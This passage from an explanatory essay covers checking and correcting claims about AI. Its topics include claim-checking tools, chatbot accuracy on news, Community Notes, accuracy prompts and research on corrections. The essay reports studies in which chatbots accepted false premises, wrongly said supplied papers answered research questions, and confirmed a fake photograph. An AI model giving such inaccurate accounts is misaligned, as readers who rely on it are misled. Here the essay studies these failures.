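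The same claim checker did worse on errors nobody had planted. Two people went through five AI-written papers and marked five sentences that claimed too much, such as a sentence about "linear classifiers" in a study that had tested only one classifier. The checker caught three of the five and also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences the people had accepted. After Nguyen and Bagci made it list what each study hadn't tested, it caught four of the five and flagged 21 of the accepted sentences. About five in six of its flags were still false alarms, and Nguyen and Bagci had written the new rules after seeing the answers.

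Other software grades how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. For *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from AI papers and had language models score each one from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), with the help of peer reviews. The best model they trained to predict these scores reached a correlation of 0.65. In one example, the model gave 0.85 to a sentence claiming to "formally prove" a result the researchers had only observed, and 0.2 to a milder version. Because other models produced the reference scores and two people checked only 30 of them, the correlation mostly measures agreement between models. James and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, and they advise treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely.

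False alarms matter because most citations are accurate. In the medical audits, about 8% of quotations had a major error. If a checker caught 90% of such errors and wrongly flagged 10% of accurate citations, then out of 1,000 citations it would flag 72 of the 80 bad ones and 92 of the 920 good ones. Fewer than half of its flags would be correct, but under 1% of the citations it passed would be bad. Such a checker would help readers decide which references to open first, but its flags would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of misquoting.

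### Chatbots as checkers

Many people skip these tools and ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six chatbots with web access on 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

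The phrasing of a question can greatly affect whether a chatbot answers it correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which the best chatbots correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about that day's news. When the questions contained one false detail, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5. Ines should therefore ask "Did Heron pass Tarn's test?" rather than "How did Heron pass Tarn's test?", which assumes that it passed.

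Chatbots can also misdescribe documents they have been given. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied 40 questions taken from newly accepted AI papers. Each system received a list of related papers, none of which answered the question. In 38 cases, a system said that one of these papers answered the question or came very close. In a separate check, an AI model rejected 26 of these 38 claims (68%, 95% confidence interval 38% to 100%). The true figure is even less certain than this interval suggests, because the checker may also have made mistakes.

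This mistake would lead people to dismiss a real discovery as old news, the reverse of what happened with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems. The systems could usually correct themselves. When Zyskind asked them to check each paper separately, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, similarly told NPR that people should ask the chatbot a second time and tell it to look at the evidence.

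Chatbots are least reliable when a claim is so new that nobody has published a check. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several models about false claims just before it published its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, but didn't say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. OpenAI and Google objected that the test had used developer access instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Full Fact's separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers were outdated or inconsistent, but none repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive political questions.

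### Why three chatbots aren't three sources

Full Fact's test included a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all labelled it real, so someone who asked all three would have received three false confirmations. After Full Fact published its article, all three answered correctly, but by then their agreement could have rested on that one article.

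Suppose each of three chatbots is wrong a quarter of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 1.6% of cases (0.25³). If they all relied on the same misleading page, that figure could be as high as 25%. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and the models search the same web. In the study of news questions, chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source. People also tend to ask each chatbot the same question, with the same false assumption in it.

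Agreement between chatbots is some evidence for a claim if they rely on different original sources, and Stanford HAI reports that they often draw on different sources for the same event. To check this, the reader has to compare the pages the chatbots cite and trace those pages back to their original sources, as with any other reports. The reader also has to check that the pages support the claim. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

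### Dismissing a true warning

Failing to find a source is strong evidence against a claim only if the source would probably be public were the claim true. People who have learned to distrust copied claims can easily forget this and treat "I couldn't find a source" as "it's false". If there is only a 10% chance that Tarn would publish anything about a real pass, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.9, and Ines's 37% falls to 34%. If the posts had said that Tarn announced the result on its website, she would have had perhaps a 95% chance of finding a true announcement. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds by 0.05, and 37% would fall to about 3%.

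A badly sourced claim can still be true. The claim that irrigation accounts for 70% of water use spread through dead-end citations, but it was roughly right. Someone who dismissed a hundred claims like the one about Heron, each with a 37% chance of being true, would wrongly dismiss about 37 of them. If those claims were warnings, that could be much worse than passing on a few false alarms.

The costs of the two errors determine how probable a claim has to be before someone acts on it:

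break-even probability = cost of acting on a false claim / (cost of acting on a false claim + cost of ignoring a true one)

With Ines's figures of 20 and 60 hours, this is 25%. If ignoring a real pass would lose 180 hours, because her colleagues would have no time to protect their own systems, it falls to 10%. An accusation raises it. Suppose the posts had accused a named engineer at Tarn of faking the test, and publishing a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as staying silent about a true one. Ines would then need to be at least 90% sure before publishing it, though at 37% she would still have good reason to keep asking questions.

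## What corrects a false claim once it has spread

Checking a claim before repeating it, as Ines did, keeps one person from passing on a mistake, but it doesn't help people who have already read it. Platforms and researchers have tried to reach those people with corrections, and to get others to pause before sharing. Most tests of these methods used false stories about health or politics, so they are only a rough guide to claims about AI.

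### Reminders before people share

The easiest remedy is to remind people that accuracy matters. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, randomly assigned 856 people to two groups. One group began by judging whether a single headline, unrelated to COVID-19, was accurate. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. The gap in willingness to share true and false headlines was nearly three times as large in the group that had judged a headline first.

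Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with newer headlines. They found no effect among their first 701 participants. The rules of the replication programme then required them to recruit 882 more. In the combined sample, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 1.4 times as large with the accuracy reminder as without it, which they estimated was about half the original effect. Testing a second time raises the chance of a false positive, and they didn't adjust for that.

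Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.341 to 0.309, which they report as a 10% drop. Willingness to share true ones barely changed. The gap between the two grew by 72%, a large percentage because the gap was tiny to begin with. Pennycook and Rand included their unpublished experiments so that failed ones weren't left out, but other teams may still get weaker results, as Roozenbeek and colleagues did.

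People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, ran trials on real platforms. In a Facebook trial with 33 million users, they replaced about three ordinary ads per person over three weeks with reminders about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder cut the number who did so in the next hour by 2.6%, from roughly 219 to 213 in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, they detected no effect. On Twitter, people in the treatment group saw about three reminders a day for at least eight days and were 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content. Reminders seem to have a small effect for as long as people keep receiving them.

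In June 2020, Twitter began asking some users, before they retweeted an article, whether they had read it. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* quotes the company's own results. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and they opened articles before retweeting them 33% more often. Twitter's post didn't give the starting rates. If 30 people in 100 had been opening articles before retweeting, a 33% rise would bring that to 40, and most would still be sharing articles without opening them. The prompt also checked only for clicks made on Twitter, as Nieman Lab pointed out, so it appeared even for people who had read the article elsewhere.

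Such a prompt would have done little to correct the claim about Pilot-4. Someone who opened the news story wouldn't have learned about the ten tries, because the reporter never had that detail. A forecaster needs a reminder to open the system card instead.

### Notes on posts that are already spreading

On X, volunteers write Community Notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Two teams measured the effects of notes by comparing posts that received one with similar posts whose proposed notes were never displayed.

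Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated that reposts fell by 62.0% after a note appeared, but by only 15.3% over the post's first 36 hours. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, got 46.1% after the note and 11.6% overall. The two figures are related in a simple way:

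overall reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note

Dividing the overall figure by the later one gives about 25% for both teams, so roughly three quarters of the reposts came before the note. The note may not have caused all of the later drop, since a post that earns a note may be more obviously wrong than one that doesn't, and people may be criticising it in the replies.

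Slaughter and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison between the reach of a claim and the reach of its correction. The average post with a note had 2.73 million views two days after the note appeared. The note had prevented about 160,000 views, or 13.5% of the growth expected after it appeared, so about 1.02 million of the actual views came after the note. The note could therefore have appeared in only about 37% of views, and some of those viewers presumably scrolled past it. The same comparison isn't possible for the AI cases traced earlier, because some of the exaggerated posts have view counts but their corrections don't.

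Notes are late because people have to write them and then agree on them. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appeared, while posts without notes got half of their first 36 hours of reposts within 5.75 hours. They calculated that displaying every note at two hours would have cut total reposts by 53.1%. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until somebody writes the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict. Nearly 88% of those notes never got enough ratings for a verdict.

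AI now writes some Community Notes, which has helped more with coverage than with speed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the notes shown on X, mostly on posts where no human had proposed one. But in a field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the AI notes that were rated "helpful" took a median of 7.38 hours to earn that rating, compared with 5.90 for human notes. Raters found a smaller share of the AI notes helpful (13% against 18%), though they also rejected fewer as unhelpful. The AI was at a disadvantage because it had to submit its notes later.

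Notes also seem to have little effect on the later posting of the people they correct. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after each correction. After a first note, the average account's posting changed by −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 2.6%. The quarter of accounts that a GPT model rated most misleading posted 10.2% more. Annoyance at the note could explain this increase, but the study can't confirm it.

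According to the University of Rochester, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when a note on it was public than when only other contributors could see the note. Deleting a post stops it from spreading further, but it also means that people who come back to the post won't see a correction there.

### What people believe after a correction

People who accept a correction may still reason as if the false claim were true. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In one test story, a football team drops its star player before a big match, supposedly because he failed a drug test, and the chairman then says that this wasn't the reason. Some readers still mention drugs when asked later how the team could avoid such a situation.

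*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small part of a false claim's influence remained after correction. Corrections worked less well if people had heard the claim repeatedly, if it had come from a credible source, or if time had passed between the claim and the correction. A claim about AI that reaches a ministerial briefing four months after it appeared in a system card meets all three conditions.

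In an experiment from *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, some people read a correction that referred only vaguely to the false claim and offered no alternative explanation. They mentioned the claim as often as people who had read no correction. Corrections worked when they named the claim directly or supplied an alternative explanation.

Very little evidence supported the *familiarity backfire effect*, the idea that repeating a false claim while correcting it makes people believe it more. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports that the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine flyer. Guidance for teachers and journalists nonetheless warned for years against repeating the myth. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) tried to reproduce another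 reported case and could not.

In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested whether corrections backfire when people have never seen the false claim, which is when backfire seemed most likely. The corrections didn't backfire immediately or a week later. A third experiment used stories chosen to make readers doubt the correction, with mixed results. So a researcher can usually repeat a false claim about AI in order to correct it, but should be more careful if the audience has reason to distrust the correction, as it might when a company denies an accusation.

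### A disputed finding about debunking

A misleading claim has also spread within research on corrections. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis whose abstract said that attempts to debunk science misinformation "were, on average, not successful". Simmons (2025) showed in *Meaningless Means #4* that this average combined two opposite measurements. If a false story raises belief in a claim by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 20, the correction has removed half the error. But averaging the 20 points removed (+20) with the 20 points remaining (−20) gives zero.

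When Simmons analysed the measurements separately, corrections reduced belief by about 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 standard deviations of the false claim's effect remained. He warned against relying on these averages as well, because the studies differed so much.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published the same objection and found that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, counted only six such papers. They also defended the combined measure because few experiments had recorded both outcomes, and said they had never claimed that corrections had no effect.

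The count of six is probably too low. One of the disputed papers said the meta-analysis had found debunking messages "on average ineffective". Chan and Albarracin agree that this presents corrections as ineffective, but they reject the complaint because the paper was referring to their combined measure, a distinction few readers would notice.

### Papers that cite a debunking as support

Papers can cite a debunking as evidence for the idea it disputes. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) read 613 articles that cited any of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them. The effect is named after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. In one critique, Jones reanalysed some of the factory's data and found "slender or no evidence" of the effect.

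| Critique | Articles read | Affirm the effect | Neutral | Reject the effect | Cite the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul (1978) | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones (1992) | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix (2000) | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

About two thirds of the articles therefore used a critique as support for what it criticised, which Greenberg called diversion. In most of them, researchers cited it only while explaining how they had avoided the Hawthorne effect, so they took the effect for granted.

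The critiques may have persuaded people whom these counts miss. A researcher convinced by Jones would probably stop mentioning the effect and so never appear in the table. But someone who searches the literature sees only the papers that mention it, and those are overwhelmingly favourable. The same can happen to corrections of AI claims. Su and colleagues, for example, used a formula that the joke reply to Apple's paper had already dropped.

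### Who should make the correction

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim. The original author can also reach many of the same readers, but has a motive to understate the mistake. After the Erdős posts, Bubeck said people had misunderstood him. Ars Technica's editor was more direct, admitting that the quotations in its article on the rogue agent were fabricated.

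Organisations that hold the underlying data can settle questions that outsiders can't. METR explained in a note which conclusions its time-horizon graph couldn't support, and MIT could investigate the records behind the materials paper, while readers saw only the finished tables. But such organisations can be slow or secretive, as MIT was for more than three months.

An outside reporter has less reason to defend the claim but depends on sources who are willing to talk. Orosz, for example, relied on former Builder.ai employees. His correction reached his subscribers, but not everyone who had laughed at the story elsewhere.

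It is less clear how much a corrector's reputation matters. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* describes an experiment in which people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) found that the source's reliability mattered only when they had prepared participants beforehand to resist misinformation. For most AI claims, it is probably best for whoever holds the data to supply the facts and for the claim's original author to post them. Outsiders are most useful when neither wants to comment.

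### Habits for forecasters and safety researchers

The most useful habit is to put the caveat in the same post or figure as the result. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. Many people share links without reading them, and even a note that appears after two hours is too late for the first readers. Readers see a caveat inside the chart along with the claim, and it stays in screenshots of the chart. Larkfield could have done this in one line by titling its chart "31 of 50 short programs repaired within ten tries, 18 on the first".

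Dates and version numbers help readers notice when two figures come from the same study. Chuai and colleagues' preprint on Community Notes reports that notes cut reposts by 62.0%. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, which summarises the published version, gives 61.2%, and *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites 61%. A reader could easily mistake these for three studies that agree. Slaughter and colleagues handled a revision well by stating on the first page of their later version that they had fixed a software error, that this changed their average effects by no more than 8%, and that no result changed direction.

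Forecasters should announce their revisions as prominently as the original forecast, and give the old date, the new date and the reason. Otherwise, people who defer to them may keep repeating the old date for months. The experiment on vague corrections suggests that "our views have evolved" would do little, and that people need to hear which number is out of date or what replaces it. The AI Futures Project's dated updates do this.

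A correction belongs where the claim first appeared. Notes work as well as they do because they appear on the post itself, while fact-checkers' websites reach far fewer people. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which more than half of American adults had never visited one. Weil could have left his Erdős post up and edited it, if X allowed that, or added a reply that identified the mistake and gave readers a true account to replace it, something like "GPT-5 found ten solutions that were already published. It did not solve the problems."

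Finally, researchers should give critics access to their data. Simmons could separate the two measurements only because Chan and Albarracin had posted their data and code, and Butler and colleagues could run the same code. Simmons also sent Chan and Albarracin a draft and linked to their response. Critics of the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail still can't calculate the true rate, because the researchers never released the interview answers. AI companies can't always publish logs that describe how to attack a system, but they can show them to an evaluator who is free to disagree in public.

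### What these habits cost

All of this takes time, and a warning that arrives late may be useless. Ines gave the Heron claim a 37% chance of being true, and sending a warning at once would waste an expected 12.6 hours of her colleagues' time. Suppose that, if the claim is true, they would lose 10 hours of preparation for each day she waits, an expected loss of 3.7 hours per day. Waiting for a definite answer is then worthwhile if she can get it within about three days (12.6/3.7 is 3.4). If the daily loss were 100 hours instead of 10, she would have about eight hours. If she can't get an answer in time, she should send the warning and say what she hasn't checked.

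Efforts to correct false claims can also make people warier of accurate ones. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports a trial in which tips for judging news reduced the share of people who rated a false cancer headline as accurate from 28% to 23%. The tips made people less willing to share false headlines and, to a lesser extent, accurate ones.

A course in scepticism can cause more mistakes than it prevents when most claims are true. Imagine a reader who believes all of the 100 AI claims she sees in a month, 80 of which are true. If the course led her to reject a quarter of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones, she would avoid five mistakes and make eight new ones. Accuracy reminders seem safer in this respect, since they left people's willingness to share true headlines almost unchanged.

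A correction can limit the damage by stating what is still true. A correction from Weil, for example, could have added that finding solutions the site's keeper had missed was useful in itself.
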